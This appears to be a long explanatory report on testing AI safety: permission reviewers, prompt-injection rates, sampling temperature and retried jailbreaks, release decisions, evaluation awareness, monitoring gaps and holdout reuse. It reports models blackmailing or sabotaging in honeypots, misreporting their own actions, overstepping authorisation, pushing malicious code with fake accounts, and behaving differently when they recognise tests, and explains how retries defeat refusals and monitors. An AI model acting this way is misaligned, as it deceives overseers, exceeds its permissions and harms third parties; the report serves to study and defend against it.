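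OpenAI gives these rates without the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 100%. The rates also measure only whether the agent asked for approval, and Anthropic's study shows that asking may achieve little if the user approves without reading. OpenAI partly addressed this with Watch Mode, which pauses the agent when it is working somewhere sensitive, such as a bank account, and the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

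Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, starts in a sandbox enforced by the operating system. By default, the sandbox limits the agent's changes to the project folder and blocks network access. Three common policies determine when Codex asks for approval: before any command outside a trusted set, only when it needs to leave the sandbox, or never. Requests go to the user by default, but the user can have a separate agent, Auto-review, approve or refuse them.

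In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. The sandbox also protects against mistakes by the reviewer, since a command that runs inside it can't send data out if the network is off. But Codex, like Claude Code, can edit project files without a review, so it would have the same gap AmPermBench found.

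Auto-review refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. Anthropic's classifier caught 83%, but the figures aren't comparable because Anthropic's cases were real. Auto-review also refused 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. That figure covers three kinds of attack, and it fell to 90.2% when Trębacz and colleagues included others, such as destructive deletions. They say that most of the missed cases weren't serious enough to block and that researchers often agreed with the decision. They may be right, but deciding which misses matter after seeing them lets the result shape the requirement. Setting a written severity limit before the test would avoid this.

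OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer that receives more information than Anthropic's, including the results of commands and the agent's visible messages. It could use this information to check who owns a job that the agent wants to cancel, but it is more exposed to planted instructions. It stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews.

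Anthropic commissioned a comparison from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI has since released a newer version of Auto-review. The comparison is weak evidence of how well Anthropic's classifier works, because almost no attacks succeeded against Claude models even without permission checks (0.09% on average). Auto-review prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked against GPT-5.6 Sol.

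## Sampling temperature and repeated attempts

Trajectory Labs tried each of its 72 prompt injections ten times. A single try would have been an unreliable test, because a model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. How often that happens depends partly on the sampling temperature.

### From scores to probabilities

A model gives each candidate for the next token a score, $z_i$. The softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities at temperature $T$:

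$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

Suppose that a harmful request leaves three candidates for the first token of the answer:

| First token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I", as in "I can't help with that" | 4 | 86.7% | 66.5% |
| "Sorry" | 2 | 11.7% | 24.5% |
| "Sure" | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% |

Doubling the temperature makes "Sure" more than five times as likely. The first token strongly influences the rest of the answer, though it doesn't determine it. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens.

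At temperature 0, the model always takes the token with the highest score (greedy decoding), but its answers can still vary between runs. Servers process requests in batches, and the mix of requests in a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can determine which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of greedy answers were identical from one run to the next, and that the verdict on whether the model had refused changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

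### What one answer per prompt misses

Safety benchmarks typically take one answer per prompt, often at temperature 0, as Broadwater (2026) points out in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. If a model refuses a prompt nine times in ten, a single test will record a refusal 90% of the time. But someone who sends the prompt ten times has a 65% chance of getting an answer. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

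$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1\%$ and $k = 1{,}000$, this is about 63%. The formula assumes that attempts are independent. That is reasonable when someone resends the same prompt in a new conversation, because each answer is a fresh draw from the same probabilities.

To keep the chance that any of $k$ attempts succeeds below a small limit $\alpha$, the developer needs $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, to be below roughly $\alpha/k$. For a limit of 1% over 1,000 attempts, that is one in 100,000. Supporting this claim for just one prompt would take about 300,000 attempts with no successes.

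An average over prompts can hide where the failures are. For example, two models could each comply with 1% of harmful requests on a 1,000-prompt test. The first has a 1% chance of complying with each prompt, while the second complies half the time with 20 prompts and never with the other 980. A test with one answer per prompt will find about ten failures in either model. With 100 attempts per prompt, the first model would comply at least once on about 63% of the prompts, and the second on 2%. But an attacker who knows one of the second model's 20 weak prompts needs only two attempts on average, compared with 100 for the first model. Developers can tell the two models apart only by sampling each prompt several times.

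### How much refusals vary

Researchers have known since 2023 that changing the decoding settings alone can weaken refusals in open models. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary in four such models, using 876 harmful prompts from two public collections. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model then labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers. The next table gives the share of prompts whose label changed across the five runs at a single temperature.

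| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these changes are between a refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average share of prompts that changed across all 20 runs fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, while the 15 prompts about self-harm were very stable. Higher temperatures made the models less consistent without making them comply more often. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1.0, perhaps because some answers were too incoherent to count.

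For Llama, a single answer at temperature 1.0 matched the majority label of the five runs 90.3% of the time, compared with 98.7% at temperature 0. This measure is too loose for a safety test because a prompt that gets four refusals and one harmful answer counts as refused.

Larsen also estimates how many attempts an attacker would need. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt, at least one of the 20 answers fully complied, and the median for these was two attempts. This group excludes most prompts that produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, because 20 answers are too few to reveal them. The median therefore describes the prompts that most easily produce harmful answers and is little help in predicting how the others would hold up against a persistent attacker.

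Broadwater found more failures at higher temperatures. With 100 answers per prompt at each setting, a small Gemma model failed 5.5% of the time at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In a comparison of four models on about 225 prompts, with three answers each at temperature 0, about 82% of model-prompt pairs had no failures. Most of the failures came from a small number of prompts, several of which failed all three times.

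The average failure rate has the same expected value whether a tester takes one independent answer per prompt or 100. The share of prompts that fail at least once rises with more samples, and this is the figure that matters when attackers can retry. Broadwater's claim that testing with few samples systematically underestimates the failure rate is true of this share but not of the average rate.

Howard and colleagues tested much higher temperatures on seven open models and 2,650 prompts. In any one run at temperature 2, the models still refused an average of 91.9% of the prompts they had refused under greedy decoding. But depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of those prompts got a coherent, non-refusing response in at least one of ten samples. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of not being refused in each run, about 57% would have escaped refusal at least once in ten runs. The observed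 shares are lower, partly because the failures cluster on certain prompts and partly because some of the non-refusals were incoherent text. Some of the prompts were harmless, so for those, losing the refusal was an improvement.

Their remedy is to generate a short greedy answer first. If it begins like a refusal, the system completes and returns it. Otherwise, the system discards it and samples at the high temperature. This raised the share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3% and added at most 4.3% to the typical response time for other prompts. It also removes most of the benefit of retrying, since an attacker who resends a refused prompt will usually get the same refusal. The method does not block harmful prompts that the model answers under greedy decoding.

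The models in these studies are open and mostly small, except for GPT-4o in Broadwater's comparison. Larger models may be more consistent, so the percentages are a poor basis for estimating how often a current flagship model would fail.

### Which customers can still change the temperature

Earlier Gemini models accepted temperatures from 0 to 2, with a default of 1. New models ignore the setting, and Google plans for future generations to return an error when it is set. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to remove it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* set out similar rules.

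| Models | Can customers set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | No. Customers should leave it out, and some values cause an error |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and later | No |

Some reasoning models run at a fixed temperature, which helps with safety testing because the developer has only one temperature to check. Their answers still aren't deterministic, so attackers can retry. Customers can also choose how much these models reason before answering, so a safety requirement needs to cover that setting too. People who run an open model on their own hardware can use any temperature.

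If a developer tests a model at temperature 0 but the product runs at 1, the developer hasn't checked whether the product meets the requirement. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* warns that the service ignores any temperature a customer sends for Claude Opus 4.7, so a tester who overlooked this could compare five temperatures and unknowingly measure the same one each time. Gemini 3 accepts low temperatures, but Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* cautioned that values below 1.0 could make the model loop or reason less well. A test at 0 might therefore measure worse performance than customers get.

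### Random graders and monitors

Most of these tests use a language model as the grader, and its verdicts can also vary. Larsen ran one grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, at its default temperature of 1.0. Qwen 2.5 gave identical answers in all five runs at temperature 0 for 154 prompts, but the grader labelled those answers inconsistently for nine of the prompts. For Llama, the grader was inconsistent on only one of 643 such prompts. At least nine of the 81 changes Larsen counted for Qwen 2.5 at temperature 0 therefore came from the grader alone.

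A second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with Haiku on 89.1% of about 35,000 answers. That is less impressive than it sounds, because both graders labelled most answers as refusals and would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} \approx 0.62.$$

The graders also differed in how strict they were. Haiku labelled 8.3% of the answers as full compliance, and Llama labelled 5.6%. If a requirement allowed at most 7%, the same answers would pass with Llama and fail with Haiku. Repeated grading can average out randomness but not a consistent difference like this one. The developer needs human labels to determine which grader is more accurate.

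Testers often set a grader's temperature to 0, as in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. This makes the verdicts more repeatable but no more accurate, since the grader may make the same mistake each time. Testers mostly can't set the temperature on the newest models, but they can grade each answer several times and take the majority verdict instead.

Randomness in a monitor's scores means it can flag a conversation on one run and miss it on another. Suppose a harmful conversation gets an average score of 0.85 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.8. If the scores follow a bell curve, the monitor misses the conversation 16% of the time, and an attacker who repeats it ten times has an 82% chance of getting at least one copy past. Averaging four independent scores would halve the standard deviation and cut the miss rate to 2.3%, but it would take four times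 as much compute. A probe that reads activations has no sampling step, so it gives almost the same score each time for the same text.

Because results are random, developers can also pass a test by rerunning it until the system passes. A system with a 30% chance of passing any one run will pass at least one of five independent runs 83% of the time. Each rerun is effectively another candidate, like the fifty wordings in the earlier example. Developers can avoid this by deciding on the number of runs in advance and counting all of them.

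### Writing the requirement

An honest requirement on temperature gives the permitted range and the number of attempts, and sets a limit that must hold at the worst temperature in the range. An invented example:

> At every temperature from 0 to 1, at most 2% of harmful prompts produce a harmful answer at least once in 100 attempts. The tests must establish this with 95% confidence.

To check one temperature, a developer could draw 300 harmful prompts at random and send each 100 times. The system passes if no more than one prompt produces a harmful answer. The test requires 30,000 answers, but confidence in the result depends on the number of prompts, because more answers to the same prompts give no information about the prompts that weren't drawn.

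A developer who reported only the best temperature would repeat the best-of-fifty mistake. Requiring the system to pass at every tested temperature avoids this and needs no correction for the number of tests. If the system exceeds the limit at one temperature, it can pass overall only by passing the test at that temperature, which happens at most 5% of the time.

A developer who permits a range of temperatures should test several values within it, because the highest isn't always the worst. In Larsen's tests, Qwen 3 was slightly less consistent at 0.7 than at 1.0.

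The number of attempts depends on what the deployment allows. If the developer bans accounts after ten flagged requests, ten attempts may be a realistic limit for one account, but an attacker can open several accounts. The developer should also test the complete system with its classifiers running. A classifier that always gives the same text the same score will keep blocking a prompt it has blocked once, so the attacker has to reword it.

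## Safety tests that decide releases

A limit on harmful answers at a given temperature is numerical, so a product either meets it or doesn't. But Anthropic and OpenAI have described mostly qualitative standards for deciding whether a whole model is safe enough to release.

### How the companies state the bar

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which dangers the company plans for and how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. Version 3, adopted in February 2026, relies less on pass-or-fail thresholds for a model's capabilities and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes the policy's design principle as flexibility and a "strong argument". He thinks the policy depends on trust, because Anthropic can change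 it at any time.

Anthropic makes the argument in regular risk reports. The August edition, *Risk Report* (2026), makes the central claim that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that shows up across many situations. Anthropic bases this claim on four lines of evidence. It considers such misalignment unlikely given its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of these models, and somewhat unlikely given the training it actually used and its experiments with deliberately adversarial training.

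Whether these four add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. If each one independently cut the probability to a third of what it was, all four would cut it to about 1% of its starting value. If they all relied on the same tests having worked, all four would lower it little more than one would. Anthropic's experience with earlier models probably comes in large part from similar assessments, so a flaw in its testing could weaken at least two of the four.

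Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also records a safeguards target from February 2026, for an internal method of finding jailbreaks to match or beat all the company's bounty participants combined. Anthropic would judge this by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate", which left the scoring rule open until the results came in.

In its account of the work leading up to its Astra models, OpenAI similarly asks for "a very high standard for alignment" in models with advanced hacking abilities, and for safeguards that can rapidly detect and contain unauthorised actions. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before employees can use it, so a bad result can stop a model well before launch.

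Unlike a numerical limit, a standard in words gives developers no exact score to tune towards, but it lets them decide what counts as good enough after they have seen the results. They could limit both problems by setting numerical limits for individual tests in advance and using the overall judgment only to block releases that meet those limits.

### What a safety score measures

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a guide to designing, running and reporting these tests, explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests somebody built. It says that a safety evaluation, unlike a test of ability, measures whether the model's response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe that harm would be. The cases should include people who ask for something harmful and people with harmless intentions who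 could still get hurt, such as someone asking about the right dose of a drug. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for its grants, recommends counting over-refusal as a failure alongside harm, and stating precisely what passes and what fails.

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any safety evaluation measured and what claims the results support. A test of 500 questions about drug doses supports a claim about how the model answers similar questions, but it is very weak evidence about whether the model would lie about its own actions. A single "safety score" might still average results from tests of both.

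Developers can now automate the tuning as well. *Automating eval design and hillclimbing with Claude* (Martin, 2026) presents one command that has Claude build an evaluation for an application and another that has it improve the application against that evaluation, one change at a time. Martin warns that it is hard to do this "without fooling yourself". With automation, a developer might try hundreds of revisions instead of ten, which makes it more likely that some score well by chance and makes a holdout set more important.

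Tests also become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when nearly every model gets the top score, so the scores no longer show which model is better. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability. Safety tests saturate too. Two models can both pass all 300 cases in a test even if one fails 1% of the time and the other once in a million.

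### Training on cases like the test

Developers can also raise a safety score by retraining the model. Retraining goes beyond changing a deployment setting, but developers still choose between versions by their test results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared retraining methods at Anthropic and then checked the results on separate tests.

The main tests were honeypots, fictional situations in which a model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. For example, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and finds evidence of the engineer's affair. The team averaged the rate of misbehaviour over three honeypots, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, whose initial training finished before Anthropic published the scenarios and so could not have included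 them.

The obvious approach was to have Claude generate tens of thousands of similar situations, keep the answers in which it resisted the temptation, and train on those.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| Similar situations, model resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, model resists and discusses the ethics | about 29 million | about 3% |
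| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the person has the dilemma and the model only discusses it with them, so the conversations look quite different from the test. They still worked as well as a dataset 28 times as large that resembled the test.

Training on cases like the test did not, however, reduce misbehaviour on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour and which the team had kept out of the training. The model trained on advice did best there overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed the same pattern. After Anthropic trained it on the imitation honeypots, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Kutasov and colleagues point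 out that this kind of training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A developer who used the honeypots to approve a release would therefore have been relying on a less informative test, despite the better score.

The subject of the advice data only partly explains the result. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, so the advice data would barely have helped. The team also trained on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

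One weakness is that the team chose among many versions of the training data by comparing results on the honeypots. The honeypots therefore influenced what the advice model was trained on, even though they weren't in its training data. Luck in selection can't explain a fall from 22% to 1%, though it might explain small differences among the best versions. The wider assessment is a better check, but it also covers a finite list of situations. Kutasov and colleagues say that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the honeypots doesn't guarantee how it would behave elsewhere.

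### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also did badly on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", going ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The decision to scrap the release is good evidence that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a launch, since the company had a more capable product nearly ready to sell.

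Comparing a model with its predecessor avoids having to choose an absolute limit, but the comparison is biased if the developer tuned the predecessor on the same tests. In the earlier example of fifty equally good settings, the winner had a measured miss rate of about 2% but a true rate of 5%. An equally good new system would probably miss about 5% on its first try and so appear worse. A small change from one model to the next is therefore hard to interpret without fresh tests of both. OpenAI's finding still matters, because a model that misreports its own actions is a problem whatever the baseline.

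OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In September the company had said it would concentrate on making future models safer, so the two models may differ in many ways besides the two faults. The release shows that OpenAI thought the newer model met its standard for release, but not whether the model had become more honest or only better at the tests.

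To find out, outsiders would need to know both models' failure rates on the original tests, the number of cases, and whether OpenAI had trained on those cases or similar ones. It would also help to know how many intermediate versions OpenAI had tested. The most useful evidence would be both models' results on new cases written by people who had not seen the originals.

Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions in 10% of the old cases and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2%. If the improvement is real, the newer model should also be near 2% on the fresh cases and the older one near 10%. If OpenAI had only fitted the newer model to the tests, both would be near 10%. About 140 fresh cases per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 3% and 2% would take about 3,800 per model. But OpenAI never released GPT-6.1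 Astra, so only people with internal access can make the comparison.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, which raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

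A model may be rated "low" risk because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm. The next, more capable model then needs a new safety argument, even if it gets the same scores on every alignment test.

For that review, METR had only the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and METR made minor changes that didn't alter its conclusions. METR had much more access for a second review, in November, of the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If reviewers with that much access can't be sure which side of a threshold a model is on, the threshold is too vague to settle a release by itself.

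In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

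Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. It warns that this may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. To test a claim like "GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest than GPT-6.1 Astra", an evaluator would need access to the shelved model and a set of private test cases. The evaluator would also have to limit how often OpenAI learned the results, because OpenAI could tune to the private cases without seeing them if it got a score after every revision.

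### Models that recognise a test

Even fresh, private test cases can mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It may appear in the model's reasoning or only in its internal activations.

In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appeared to influence a concrete choice. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

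The size of the effect could be small or very large. Suppose that a model recognises a share $a$ of the test scenarios, and misbehaves at a rate $m_a$ in those and $m_u$ in the others. The measured rate is

$$m = a\,m_a + (1-a)\,m_u.$$

Suppose a model recognises $a = 43\%$ of scenarios as tests and never misbehaves in them, and its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.5% (an invented figure). Its rate in the other scenarios is then $0.5\% / 0.57 \approx 0.88\%$. If the recognised and unrecognised scenarios are otherwise alike, 0.88% is also the expected rate in use, less than twice the measured rate. But the most tempting scenarios may also be the least realistic and so the easiest to recognise. If the model would have misbehaved in 10% of the recognised scenarios had it thought they were real, the overall rate would be 4.8%, almost ten times the measured rate.

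Awareness can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test.

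A model's own statements don't settle the question. In a separate analysis of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes how Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

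Changing how real a scenario looks while keeping the rest the same is a good way to measure how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. If Anthropic did this for a random sample of its audit scenarios and published the misbehaviour rates for both versions, readers could estimate how far to adjust the overall reported rate. The method would still miss the effect in any scenario where the model recognised the edited version as a test too.

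### Traffic outside the safeguards

Tests of a monitor usually measure how much it catches of the harmful activity that reaches it. If a share $c$ of all harmful activity reaches the monitor and the monitor catches a share $r$ of that, its recall in use is $c \times r$. For example, if 80% of harmful activity reaches the monitor and it catches 95% of that, it catches 76% overall.

The August risk report covers evaluations of Anthropic's offline monitoring, which reviews records of employees' Claude use after the fact. The monitoring did not yet cover all employees or all use of Claude on sensitive computing clusters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists, among the lapses Anthropic disclosed, a case in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring.

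Even a test of the monitor may cover only part of it. Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) to say that red-teamers had attacked only one key component of the monitoring system. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It judged that these errors posed little risk at that model's capability level, but that more capable models would require more rigour.

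The biggest gap was that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Claude from May 2025 to April 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that about 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model.

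The cause was a flag intended only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and logging, so nothing in this traffic could raise an alarm or reach a reviewer. During part of this period, Anthropic was measuring its classifiers' refusal rates to within hundredths of a percentage point, but no choice of threshold would have affected these conversations.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything that people had written on the platforms during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them and deliberate red-teaming another 378, which left 62. That is a small number for so much traffic, but the search may have missed others. If Anthropic has records of which red-teaming exercises produced harmful biology conversations, it can estimate how much the search missed by counting how many of those it found. That estimate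 may be too low for a contractor who was trying to avoid attention, since red-teamers have no reason to hide from a later review.

Developers can look for gaps in blocking and logging by regularly sending a test request that the system should block through every route into the model, including those for contractors and staff. One request per route is usually enough to show that a classifier is switched off, whereas measuring its miss rate takes hundreds or thousands of cases.

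## What happens when a held-out test set is reused

Adaptive data analysis is the study of how far a reused test set can mislead people, even if they never see the cases in it, and how to limit the problem. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) began the formal theory, and the same team followed it a year later with an experiment on pure noise.

### Predicting coin flips

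In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 20,000 cases, half for training and half held out. Each case had 10,000 variables, all random noise, and a label decided by a coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%.

The analyst measures how strongly each variable correlates with the label on the training set, then checks the correlation on the holdout set. The analyst keeps a variable if both correlations have the same sign and a size of at least 0.01, which is one standard deviation of the correlations expected by chance. The analyst then builds a classifier that predicts the label by a vote of the 500 kept variables with the strongest training correlations, and tests it on the holdout set. Over 100 runs, the average accuracy was more than 63% on both the training and holdout sets, but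 50% on fresh data.

The arithmetic is simple. About 500 of the 10,000 variables pass both checks by luck, and their holdout correlations average about 0.0153. One such variable is useless, but the expected holdout accuracy of 500 voting together is

$$\Phi(\sqrt{500} \times 0.0153) \approx 63\%,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The final test failed because the analyst had already used the holdout set to pick the variables.

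### Why follow-up questions need more data

Suppose that an analyst asks $k$ questions, each about the average of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's accuracy. If the analyst fixes all of them before seeing any results, and the $n$ holdout cases are independent random draws, the chance that any answer is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The required sample size then grows only with $\log k$. Getting every answer to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 740 cases for one question, 2,100 for a thousand and 3,500 for a million.

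By the same formula, 10,000 holdout cases are enough to measure 10,001 classifiers to within 2.5 points if the analyst chooses all the classifiers in advance. The simulated analyst took about that many measurements, but the last one was off by 13 points. The earlier measurements had revealed which variables happened to match the holdout labels. Each chance match contributed a tiny error, and the last classifier combined 500 of these errors, all in the same direction.

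When each question can depend on all the earlier answers and the analyst gets exact scores, the sample may have to grow in proportion to $k$, the number of questions. General methods that add random noise to the answers reduce this to about $\sqrt{k}$. With noisy answers, going from 100 questions to 10,000 takes ten times as many cases, compared with 100 times for exact scores and about 1.6 times for questions fixed in advance.

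Allouah and Duchi (2026) state in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the amount of test data needed to answer $k$ general adaptive questions grows as $\sqrt{k}$ for a fixed accuracy and confidence. This is a worst case, in which the analyst may choose any question based on everything learned so far and the data can take a huge number of forms. When the data can take fewer forms, some methods can answer far more questions with the same amount of data, but Dwork and colleagues note that these methods are not computationally efficient.

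### Thresholdout

To make a holdout set reusable, Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between it and the analyst, who can still study the training set freely. For each question, the algorithm does the following:

1. It calculates the score on both sets.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score. It adds noise to the threshold so that the analyst can't work out exactly where the limit is.
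3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and takes one unit off a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

A developer tuning a monitor would use the calibration set as Thresholdout's training set. Suppose a new setting catches 97% of the harmful calibration cases and 96% of the holdout cases, and the threshold is four points. Thresholdout will probably return 97%, and the developer learns only that the sets roughly agree. If the setting instead catches 88% of the holdout cases, the developer gets a figure such as 88.6%, and the remaining budget falls by one unit.

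In the coin-flip experiment, a threshold of four points and noise on the scale of one point were enough to stop the overfitting. Thresholdout's reported accuracy was off by at most four points. In a second experiment, 20 of the variables carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

The proof that this works uses differential privacy, an idea from research on protecting personal data. A randomised procedure $A$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if changing any one case in the data set $S$, to give $S'$, barely changes the probability of any result $y$:

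$$\Pr[A(S) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S') = y].$$

This prevents anyone from learning much about one patient in a medical database. It also prevents an analyst from learning much about one test case in a holdout set, and so from fitting a classifier to the quirks of particular cases. The guarantee still holds after any further processing of the answers, so it also covers questions that nobody foresaw.

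For Thresholdout, $\varepsilon = B/(\tau n)$, where $B$ is the budget and $\tau$ sets the amount of noise. To keep holdout averages within $\tau$ of the truth, the simplest version of the proof needs $\varepsilon \le \tau$, which limits the budget to

$$B \le \tau^2 n.$$

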